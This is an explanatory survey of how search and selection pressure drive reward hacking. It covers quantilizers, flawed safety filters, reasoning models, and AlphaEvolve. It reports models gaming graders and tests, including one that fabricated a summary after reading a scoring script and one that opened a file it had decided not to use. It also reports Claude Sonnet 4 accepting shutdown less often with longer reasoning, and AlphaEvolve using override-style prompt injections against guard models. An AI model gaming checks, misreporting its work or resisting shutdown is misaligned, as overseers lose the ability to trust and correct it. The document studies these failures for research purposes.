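The tests of these methods used small models, mostly on math.

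| Method | Largest model that wrote the answers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-$n$, Best-of-Poisson, HedgeTune | 1.4 billion parameters | Summaries and general instructions |
| Inference-time pessimism | 7 billion | Math, and multiple-choice math and chemistry, with a preliminary test on general instructions |
| Caution | 3 billion | Math and mixed reasoning |
| Best-of-Tails | 7 billion | Math, multiple-choice math and chemistry, and general instructions |

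Plain best-of-$n$ also has a good defense, because Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal by win rate when $n$ is well chosen. Huang and colleagues look at the average true score instead. A few badly overrated answers can lower that average a lot, but they affect win rate less because it counts only which of two answers is better.

Even by their own measure, Huang and colleagues found that many of the differences between pessimism and best-of-$n$ were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because answers to their tasks are either right or wrong. Every correct answer then needs the same boost, and in that case their theory predicts that best-of-$n$ with a good $n$ is close to optimal. The difference might be larger for proofs or essays, which vary more in quality.

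A developer who can measure the true result at several values of $n$ can therefore stop raising $n$ before the result gets worse, and may gain little from a softer rule. Softer rules are more useful when nobody knows the right $n$, or when it differs from one question to the next.

### Selecting behind a flawed safety filter

Many systems first remove outputs that a safety model flags and then pick the remaining output with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when this filter makes mistakes. They define safety hacking as selecting an output that passes the filter but is unsafe.

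In the simplest example, 39% of outputs are safe and pass, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe outputs that pass have a lower average reward score than the safe ones (0.2 versus 0.8), but their scores have five times the spread. With one sample, 2.3% of the outputs that pass are unsafe. With 8,192 samples, the selected output is unsafe 99.96% of the time, even though the filter is just as accurate.

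Soft selection limits this effect but can't remove it. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the outputs that pass are unsafe, the chance of selecting one differs from $\kappa$ by at most

$$\sqrt{(C - 1)\,\kappa\,(1 - \kappa)}$$

where $C$ is the same quantity as before, measured against the outputs that pass. With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $C = 5$, the chance could still be as high as 21%.

Wachi and colleagues also tested real components. They drew 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. A separate classifier judged which responses were unsafe. The share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When they kept the same responses and filter but replaced Beaver with a Skywork reward model, the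 share fell to 6.8%.

With the Skywork model, a version of inference-time pessimism was less safe than best-of-$n$, at 8.7%. Hard selection helps when the reward model ranks safe answers above unsafe ones, and a soft rule gives up part of that benefit.

### When the rule applies at every step

The guarantees cover a single choice among complete outputs. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and quantilizes each one with $q = 1/2$. The factors of 2 multiply, as in any step-by-step search, so a particular sequence of steps can become $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely. $C$ multiplies too when the steps are independent. Quantilizing the whole plan once would keep the limit at 2, but the agent would then have to write and score complete plans, which gives up the main advantage of step-by-step search.

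This matters less if the harms add up. When the shop answers 1,000 customers separately and each reply affects only one of them, expected harm at most doubles for each reply, so the total at most doubles too. But an agent can do harm by combining steps that are each harmless. Downloading a file, running it and deleting a log are all routine, but a guarantee about single steps doesn't cover their combined effect.

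Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search and agents from their theory because these methods use earlier scores to decide what to generate next, which may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does. They did not measure whether this happens.

### The dial between safety and capability

Every soft rule has a setting for how hard to select. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents this setting as a matter of risk tolerance, because choosing from a smaller top fraction makes the system more effective and riskier.

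If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, a quantilizer's average score is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean at $q = 0.1$, 2.7 at $q = 0.01$ and 3.4 at $q = 0.001$. Each tenfold reduction in $q$ also multiplies the limit on expected harm by ten. The higher score shows up on the next benchmark, but the harm may be rare, and its limit is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, which nobody has measured. A developer with competitors therefore has a reason to keep lowering $q$.

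Critics object that adjusting $q$ trades safety against capability without solving the underlying problem. Suppose a useful research plan appears in one out of a billion samples from the base distribution. To return it even half the time, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of at most two in a billion. The guarantee is then worth very little, because it allows up to 500 million times the base distribution's expected harm.

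The objection holds for the most ambitious uses. If an exploit and an excellent answer are equally rare and have the same proxy score, no rule based only on base probabilities and scores can favor the excellent answer. That takes new information, such as caution's measure of familiarity or a better scorer. A softer rule can still be worthwhile for modest gains. In the shop example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ raises the average predicted rating from 3.8 to 4.2 and sends the false promise once in a thousand replies, no matter how many drafts the model writes.

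## Does longer reasoning act as internal search, and does it lead to reward hacking?

Soft selection rules need a set of finished candidates and a score for each. Developers train a reasoning model to write out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The model can therefore try and discard candidates within a single output, where no outside rule applies.

### Search inside one piece of text

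One example is CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Each move combines two numbers with one of four operations, so there are 6 × 4 possible first moves, 3 × 4 second moves and 4 third moves, or 1,152 paths in total.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 8 and the target is 24. A reasoning model might start with 8 × 3 = 24, then reject it because using the remaining 4 and 6 would change the total. It might then try 8 + 4 = 12 and 6 ÷ 3 = 2, which multiply to 24. In one reply, the model has proposed an approach, evaluated it and replaced it with another.

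External search does the same job as a chain of thought, but with separate parts for generating and judging candidates. In a chain of thought, one network does both, so a blind spot that leads it to a bad idea may also keep it from rejecting that idea. The objective can also shift. The developer's score applies during training, but at run time the model works toward whatever task the text so far suggests, and "win the game" can turn into "make the program report a win". Finally, a chain of thought follows a single path of text, so an abandoned idea stays in the context and can influence later ones, whereas a branch that beam search has pruned has no further effect.

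The usual measure of selection strength doesn't capture this kind of search. If $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ the answer to a prompt $x$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

A single reply is an ordinary draw from this distribution, so its selection strength relative to the model is zero. The change appears only when the reply is compared with answers given without reasoning. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time when it answers immediately and 80% of the time after reasoning. Parallel sampling would need about 31 immediate answers and a perfect checker to match that. But best-of-31 can make an answer at most 31 times as likely, while reasoning has no such limit because each attempt builds on earlier ones.

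### The case for calling it search

Researchers can teach a model to search by training it on the written steps of a search program. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes doing this with A*, a search algorithm, so that the model can search without outside software.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained a small model on depth-first search traces from 500,000 CountDown games, including dead ends, and another only on correct solutions. Depth-first search follows one line to its end and then returns to an earlier choice. The first model searched within one output, while the second generated many short answers and succeeded if any was right. With equal compute, the searching model did worse on CountDown, but it did better in the same comparison on hard Sudoku puzzles.

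At first, the searching model mostly imitated the program it had learned from, and it tended to make many mistakes on the same games. RL then led it to new strategies and improved its results at every compute budget. The other model got better at single attempts but lost some of its advantage from parallel sampling. Training can therefore take a search that a model learned by imitation and shape it toward a score.

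Commercial models show similar behavior. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined a math solution by OpenAI's o1 and found that it often returned to the same logical points, which the paper calls "semantic backtracking". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

Some of this search may happen without written text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers repeatedly before it answers. The model first spread probability over several answers, then concentrated it on one. In 32% of cases, it later abandoned its early choice, which improved accuracy by 34%.

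*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks roughly 15 to 40 minutes long half the time without written reasoning. A short chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model did little search. The result doesn't show that the model searches internally, though, because it may have learned to solve such tasks directly.

### The case against

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that reasoning models don't search systematically. They overlook important candidates, invent invalid ones and repeat steps they have already taken. This matters little on small problems, but the paper argues that success falls exponentially as problems grow.

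In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) saw this in logic puzzles where each clue rules out some arrangements. In the shortest solutions, the model worked through the clues in order, while in the longest it often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed its earlier deductions.

On this evidence, a chain of thought works as a search, but an unreliable one. It is much weaker than the exhaustive optimizer in older arguments about AI risk. Reward hacking may not need a stronger search, though, because an agent may find an answer file on a computer by trying only a few folders.

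### Reward hacking before and after reasoning training

An early case comes from *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in which Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told agents to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game unprompted. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. This suggested that reasoning contributes to reward hacking, but the study used a single artificial setting, and the models differed in many other ways.

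Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested the idea more broadly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, building eight settings, each with its own possible exploit.

| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different email assistant, more often than a similar email about another tool |
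| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |
| Data entry (coding) | Inventing an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Easy programming problems (coding) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
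| Hard programming problems (coding) | The same, with harder problems |

Every tested frontier model used exploits in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarize was missing, read the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary that passed.

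To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models in which developers had trained the second model from the first. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. In every pair, the second model used exploits more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A 170% increase would turn a rate of 10% into 27%.

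The smallest increase came from the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B and R1. Among the other pairs, the smallest increase was 56%. On average across models, exploits became more common in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 43% outside coding and 301% in coding, possibly because much of the RL training used coding tasks.

Part of the rise reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't make enough progress on data entry to reach the exploit. The later models also wrote more often that they could score well without doing the task, but the earlier ones may have detected this without writing it down. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they don't know whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

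### How much longer thinking adds

Reasoning training changes both what a model has learned and how long it thinks, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of six models without changing their weights. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. For the OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the developers' low and high settings.

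All six models used exploits more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort had no effect, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. That figure assumes the models' results are independent, but all six were tested in the same eight settings, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 3% suggests.

Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning effort reduced exploits. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models used exploits at least as often with no reasoning as at any other reasoning level.

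Cutting the run-time search short didn't prevent most exploits, so a good part of the behavior probably comes from what the models learned in training. However, the training pairs were open models and the effort tests used closed ones, so the results aren't directly comparable. Running both models of each pair with reasoning switched off would better separate the effects of training and run-time search.

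*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes a "reward-instilled reflex" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a habit that training has reinforced and that persists even where it no longer makes sense. Flexible pursuit adapts to whatever earns reward in a new situation, so it should improve with more reasoning, while a reflex needs little. According to the post, some widely reported problems with current models look like reflexes. The late o3 snapshot that changed its behavior to suit a grader it had only read about looks more like pursuit.

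### Finding an exploit and turning it down

Reasoning can therefore make exploits more or less likely. It can help a model notice how the grader works and plan a way around it, but it can also give the model time to recognize that its first impulse is an exploit and reject it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe both possibilities, and a simple calculation shows how they might combine.

Suppose a model that answers at once uses an exploit in a fraction $a$ of cases. Reasoning makes it reject that exploit with probability $v$. In the remaining cases, reasoning leads it to find and use a new exploit with probability $s$. The rate after reasoning is

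$$a(1 - v) + (1 - a)s$$

With $v = 30\%$ and $s = 5\%$, an exploit rate of 5% rises to about 8%, while a rate of 40% falls to 31%. The same values of $v$ and $s$ can thus make hidden exploits more common and obvious ones less common. This would explain why the effect of reasoning effort differs between settings, although nobody has measured $v$ and $s$ separately.

A model may decide against an action in its reasoning and still take it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a protein-design task meant to assess its abilities. After a checker had rejected seven designs, the model found a file containing a colleague's submission. According to its reasoning summary, it concluded that using the file would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at it, but its next command opened the file.

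Instructions can help a model reject exploits. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly prohibited the exploit in each setting, every model used it less often except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. But developers can prohibit a specific exploit only if they already know about it.

The wording of the task can matter even more. In another chess test, the agent could reach a chess engine, and the original prompt asked it to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to ask about playing "with other players". Cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games per condition. The researchers think the original sentence set an impossible task and left the agent unsure what they wanted.

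### Exploits that take little reasoning

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that a model uses an exploit when the exploit is easier than the real task. Their detector, TRACE, measures how much of the written reasoning a model needs before it can get the reward:

1. Cut the chain of thought off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
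2. Force the model to answer at each point.
3. Average the proxy reward over several such answers.
4. Plot the reward against the share of reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

The area is about 0.9 if a model can get full reward after 10% of its reasoning, and about 0.1 if it needs 90%. A score above the starting model's average counts as a sign of reward hacking.

In one math experiment, the correct answer was hidden in the problem's ID number, and a model trained with RL learned to copy it while writing what looked like an ordinary solution. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and models learned to work through a problem and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

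Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They measured both by F1 score, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on problems with leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 in math, and the other monitor scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the other monitor below 0.1.

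This counts against the idea that reward hacking comes mainly from long searches at run time. The models in these experiments could get the reward almost as soon as they began reasoning, and much of the reasoning that followed was unnecessary for getting it. The search had happened during RL training, which stored the result in the weights. A further experiment is consistent with this account. When a leaked answer was disguised as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, models took longer in training to learn the exploit but eventually earned nearly full reward.

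However, the researchers had planted these loopholes and made them easy to use, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The experiments also tested exploits that models had already learned, so they provide little evidence about how a model discovers a new one. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a late RL snapshot of o3 that put great effort into working out how its environment was graded, even when the hint was written in an obscure programming language. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones, than before.

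TRACE would probably miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as the honest solution. Wang and colleagues warn that if the detector is used as a penalty during training, models might learn exploits that show up only at the end of the reasoning, which could make this problem worse. A related concern is that GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

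### When longer reasoning makes results worse

Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate without any reward hacking. Gema and colleagues asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and surrounded them with irrelevant math. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but with more reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest.

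The R1 figures come from ranking five responses to each question by length, so some long responses may be long because the model had already gone wrong. The drop for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm, because it also appeared when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

They identified four other problems:

- OpenAI's models mostly ignored the distractions but applied complicated solutions when a simple question resembled a famous puzzle.
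- When predicting students' grades, some models moved from a good predictor, study hours, to weaker ones such as sleep and stress. Showing them a few solved examples largely fixed this.
- All the models had trouble staying focused on long logic puzzles.
- Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival. The share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning increased.

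On the same survival questions, o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 hardly changed. Trends on most of the other safety tests were flat or noisy. The survival answers are stated preferences on a multiple-choice test, so they don't show what the model would do to avoid being switched off. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning, so these failures depend heavily on the task.

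### Effort settings in 2026

Newer studies also find that effort settings have uneven effects. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but could fail tasks they solved at lower effort. *CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, found that moving from low to high effort improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning used up its limit of 20 steps.

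More effort didn't reliably make a model reconsider a faulty request either. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest of four effort levels and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

These three studies measure success and unnecessary edits, so they don't show how often current models use exploits at each effort level. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) doesn't measure this either, but it shows how effort can change the amount of selection. It gave agents four hours to improve a training algorithm and varied only the effort setting.

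| | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run (median) | 4 | 16 |
| Lines edited (median) | 18 | 246 |
| Tokens written (median) | 11,000 | 109,000 |
| Submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself | 8% | 64% |

At high effort, the agents made bolder changes and tested them against the scorer four times as often. For an agent with tools, raising the effort setting can therefore increase external search as well as internal reasoning. The agent also learns something about the scorer from each evaluation, including where the scorer is wrong.

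## What happens when evolutionary code search runs against an automatic scorer?

An evolutionary code search calls its scorer thousands of times and builds on whatever scores well, so it has many chances to find a fault in the scorer and can keep exploiting it in later rounds. Georgiev and colleagues report this "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites its better-scoring programs. The system exploited loopholes in the problem setup instead of finding genuine solutions. They say this typically happens when scorers check a condition only at selected points or rely on cheap language models that give unreliable answers. Their paper describes four cases, the clearest of which comes from a mistake in geometry.

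### A score better than the proven optimum

The problem is to find the smallest number of triangles a large network can have if it contains a given share of all possible links. A triangle is three points that all link to one another. A network with half of all possible links can be free of triangles if its points form two equal groups and every link joins one group to the other. With two thirds of the links, at least 2/9 of all triples of points must be triangles. The mathematician Razborov had already proved the exact minimum for every share of links, so the researchers knew the answer in advance.

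AlphaEvolve had to write a program that returned 100 networks. The scorer calculated the share of links and the share of triangles in each network and plotted the two numbers as a point. It then joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve tried to minimize.

The mistake was connecting the points with straight lines. The true minimum is a curve that bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line between two points on the curve can run below it. Halfway between the two networks above, at a link share of 7/12, the line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119. The search found programs that spaced their points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. This made the area smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer.

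The corrected scorer relies on the facts that removing links never adds triangles and that adding links raises the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of links. It therefore draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and the true curve can't rise above either. With only the two networks above, it assigns a triangle share of 0.222 at 7/12, which the search can lower only by supplying a better network. With this correction, the score could no longer beat the true optimum, and the search converged to the correct curve.

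The researchers noticed the exploit because they knew the optimum. On an open problem, a false record slightly better than the old one could have looked like a discovery.

### Conditions checked at a few points

Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ is zero at those points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A function picked at random would almost never pass this way, but a search will move toward such functions if negative values improve the score.

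Something similar happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. The goal was to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays as large as possible at every shift between 0 and 1. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which calculates an area from a limited number of values. The search always found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. They say they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths, a setup that improved the previous bounds on several related problems.

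The researchers blocked some other exploits in advance. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the search could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the scorer required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. For another problem they built two scorers, a fast one that could let errors through and a slower one that used exact fractions. A fast scorer allows more search in the same time, but this also gives the search more chances to find the scorer's errors.

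### When cheap language models are part of the scorer

In two further experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that could query a language model. One used a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors that hide \$0, \$100 and \$110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

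Within minutes the search found a strategy that wins \$110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy scored only \$83, because the models playing the guards couldn't reliably answer convoluted questions. Later programs kept changing the wording.

| Question to the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Logically correct but convoluted | \$83 |
| The same question, reworded | \$93 to \$94 |
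| Presented as an objective fact-check | \$96 |
| Asks the guard to answer as the truthful guard would | \$98 |
| Claims that a system error requires a truthful answer | \$103 |
| Claims that an override has suspended the guard's personality | \$110 |

The intermediate text from AlphaEvolve's language model contained an explicit proposal to use prompt injection, which is text written to override another model's instructions. The correct strategy had lost \$27 to the scorer's errors, and only manipulating the guards recovered the full amount.

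In the other experiment, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to ask simple questions of a model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The search found phrasings that made the model reveal the formula, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract it. The researchers stopped the leak by limiting the model to "yes" or "no", but the cheap model still often gave wrong answers.

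### Wrong data types and flat scores

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe a cruder exploit they saw while observing Google DeepMind's in-house experts use AlphaEvolve. Some programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. For example, if the task is to find the largest set of whole numbers up to 100 with some property, and the scorer doesn't check that the numbers are whole, a program can produce a much larger set by returning decimals.

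Partly in response, they added a test stage to AlphaEvolve's interface. Users run their scorer on a small scale before they start a compute-intensive search, and a separate agent scans the setup for known kinds of exploit. In the study that followed, 11 outside mathematicians used the system to create more than 2,300 experiments in three months. A scan for known exploits will help most with mistakes that many users repeat, such as a missing type check. The triangle scorer's mistake was specific to one problem, so the scan could easily have missed it.

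In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on three open problems and reports that the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes without a smooth score that rewards partial progress. In the earlier example of a program that needs three ideas, an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly come before the honest solution if only the finished program scores. If each idea raises the score, the honest solution takes about 3,000 attempts and will usually come first.

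Bérczi made some conditions mandatory and gave partial credit only to programs that met them. Bérczi also ran about ten separate experiments per problem, each lasting from a few hours to two days, instead of a single long one. This made it possible to close loopholes between runs.

The best-known case outside mathematics is from GPU programming. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana reported very large speedups, but outside users soon found that some of the fastest kernels didn't work properly. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

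### Overfitting is a different problem

An exploit makes the score wrong even for the cases the scorer tested, so correcting the scorer and running it again on those cases will expose the exploit. An overfitted program gets a correct score on the tested cases but does worse on others, so overfitting shows up only on new cases.

AlphaEvolve's work on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a clear example of overfitting. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an $n \times n$ grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find a method for every $n$ but scored it only on perfect squares. The scores were all correct, and AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but its results for other values of $n$ were inconsistent.

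Results can also be correct at the sizes tested but misleading about larger ones. In a problem about sums and products of sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better than the best known general construction. On closer analysis, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would be negligible for very large ones.

Bérczi guarded against a related kind of overfitting, in which a program comes to depend on the names of the points in its test cases. Renaming the points of a network doesn't change the network, so the scorers typically relabeled each case at random several times and used the worst result, or something close to it.

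In one safety application, most of the benefit carried over to new data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an existing design, the attention probe, which the table compares with two designs the search found. The training and validation data contained no very long prompts and no jailbreaks (rewordings meant to get past a model's safeguards).

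| Error on test data | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve, early design | AlphaEvolve, main design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Weighted average of all errors | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

The main design was better than the attention probe in over 96% of resampled comparisons, and about as good as the researchers' best hand-designed probes. But both of AlphaEvolve's designs missed many more jailbreaks than the attention probe did, and the average doesn't show this. The probes do detect attacks, so this isn't an exploit, but a developer who looked only at the average could deploy the early design without knowing that it missed two jailbreaks in five.

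### How one exploit takes over a population

Evolutionary search builds new programs from high-scoring ones, so later programs can inherit an exploit, whereas in best-of-$n$ an exploit in one draw doesn't make the next draw any more likely to contain it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) warns that if a single exploit with an inflated score dominates parent selection, it spreads through the population and makes the rest of the search effectively meaningless.

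The search settings, which come from an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve, show how quickly this could happen. The search keeps five separate populations, called islands, of up to five programs each. It picks a parent from the top 20% by score 70% of the time, which on a full island means the single best program, and from the rest 30% of the time.

Suppose the model writes an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, the top-scoring program on an island is chosen as the parent 70% of the time, and a child program keeps its parent's exploit 90% of the time. Once a program with the exploit has the top score on an island, the chance that the island's next program contains it rises from 0.1% to about 63% ($0.7 \times 0.9$). The copies also have inflated scores, so they replace programs without the exploit until nearly every available parent contains it.

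The islands slow the spread of an exploit but don't stop it. After every 50 programs, the search copies the top tenth of each island to its neighbors in a ring. If at least one program moves each time, an exploit can reach all five islands in two rounds of copying. Copying can spread an exploit widely, as in the run mentioned earlier, where the top 69 programs shared the same one.

### A second agent that inspects candidates

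Ishibashi and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a second agent. After the scorer runs, the agent reads the candidate's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Candidates it flags can't become parents.

They tested this on packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens. The table averages the program counts and flagged shares over two runs, and gives the best score from either run.

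| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest score, valid or not | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The check kept impossible scores out of the population, but it didn't lead to better packings. The paper says the check helps the stronger model, yet the best valid score is the same with and without it. In another version, agents could look up earlier attempts in a database. There, the check flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, and the best valid score was lower with the check (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). The check uses part of the token budget, so the stronger model wrote about a quarter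 fewer programs. With only two runs per setting, small differences in the best score are weak evidence.

The unchecked runs therefore weren't meaningless, despite scores over 10 billion. They may have found their best packings before the exploits appeared, or programs that didn't exploit the scorer may have survived on some of the islands. The paper doesn't break the results down by generation, so we can't tell whether either explanation is right.

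For this problem, a simple ceiling on the score would also have caught the impossible results. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. A ceiling wouldn't catch a program that scored 2.64 by letting the circles overlap slightly, so an agent that reads the code could be more useful there. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the second agent's judgements were correct.

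The paper also concludes that more capable models write more exploits. The stronger model wrote more programs, but this doesn't explain the difference. At a rate of 7.8%, the weaker model's roughly 200 programs would have included about 16 exploits, and the check flagged none. The second agent was itself GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it might have shared the weaker model's blind spots. However, the weaker model's unchecked runs produced no impossible scores either, which supports the paper's conclusion. The evidence comes from only two models and one task.

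### Do exploits become more common in later generations?

No one seems to have published measurements of how the frequency of exploits changes with the number of generations. Ishibashi and colleagues report only totals per run. Georgiev and colleagues' accounts suggest that longer searches are riskier, since the integration exploit always appeared eventually and the trick to extract the hidden function appeared "after a while".

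Longer runs would be more likely to contain an exploit even if the model never got better at finding them, just as larger samples are in best-of-$n$. Later programs would then inherit the exploit, making it more common in later rounds. A useful experiment would count new exploits separately from inherited copies and compare runs that remove exploits with runs that leave them in.

### What the same search got right

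AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and beat it on several. The table shows a few of the improvements.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size, in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Points on a 100 × 100 grid with no isosceles triangle | 160 | 164 |
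| Side of the smallest cube known to hold 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |

Other mathematicians had suspected that 112 points were possible on the smaller grid but had searched for months without finding a arrangement that worked. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with advice from the researchers about what a good arrangement would probably look like.

Here strong selection produced what the researchers wanted. A short program can verify an arrangement of grid points exactly by testing every set of three points. By contrast, in all four exploits that Georgiev and colleagues describe, the scorer relied on an approximation or a cheap language model.

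An unexpected score can also reveal a mistake by the researchers rather than a flaw in the scorer. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew which pairs of constants satisfied a certain inequality. They used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm this by ruling out all other pairs, but it couldn't rule out some of them. The researchers had overlooked the consequences of the condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved both.

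## Does a better checker make strong search safe?

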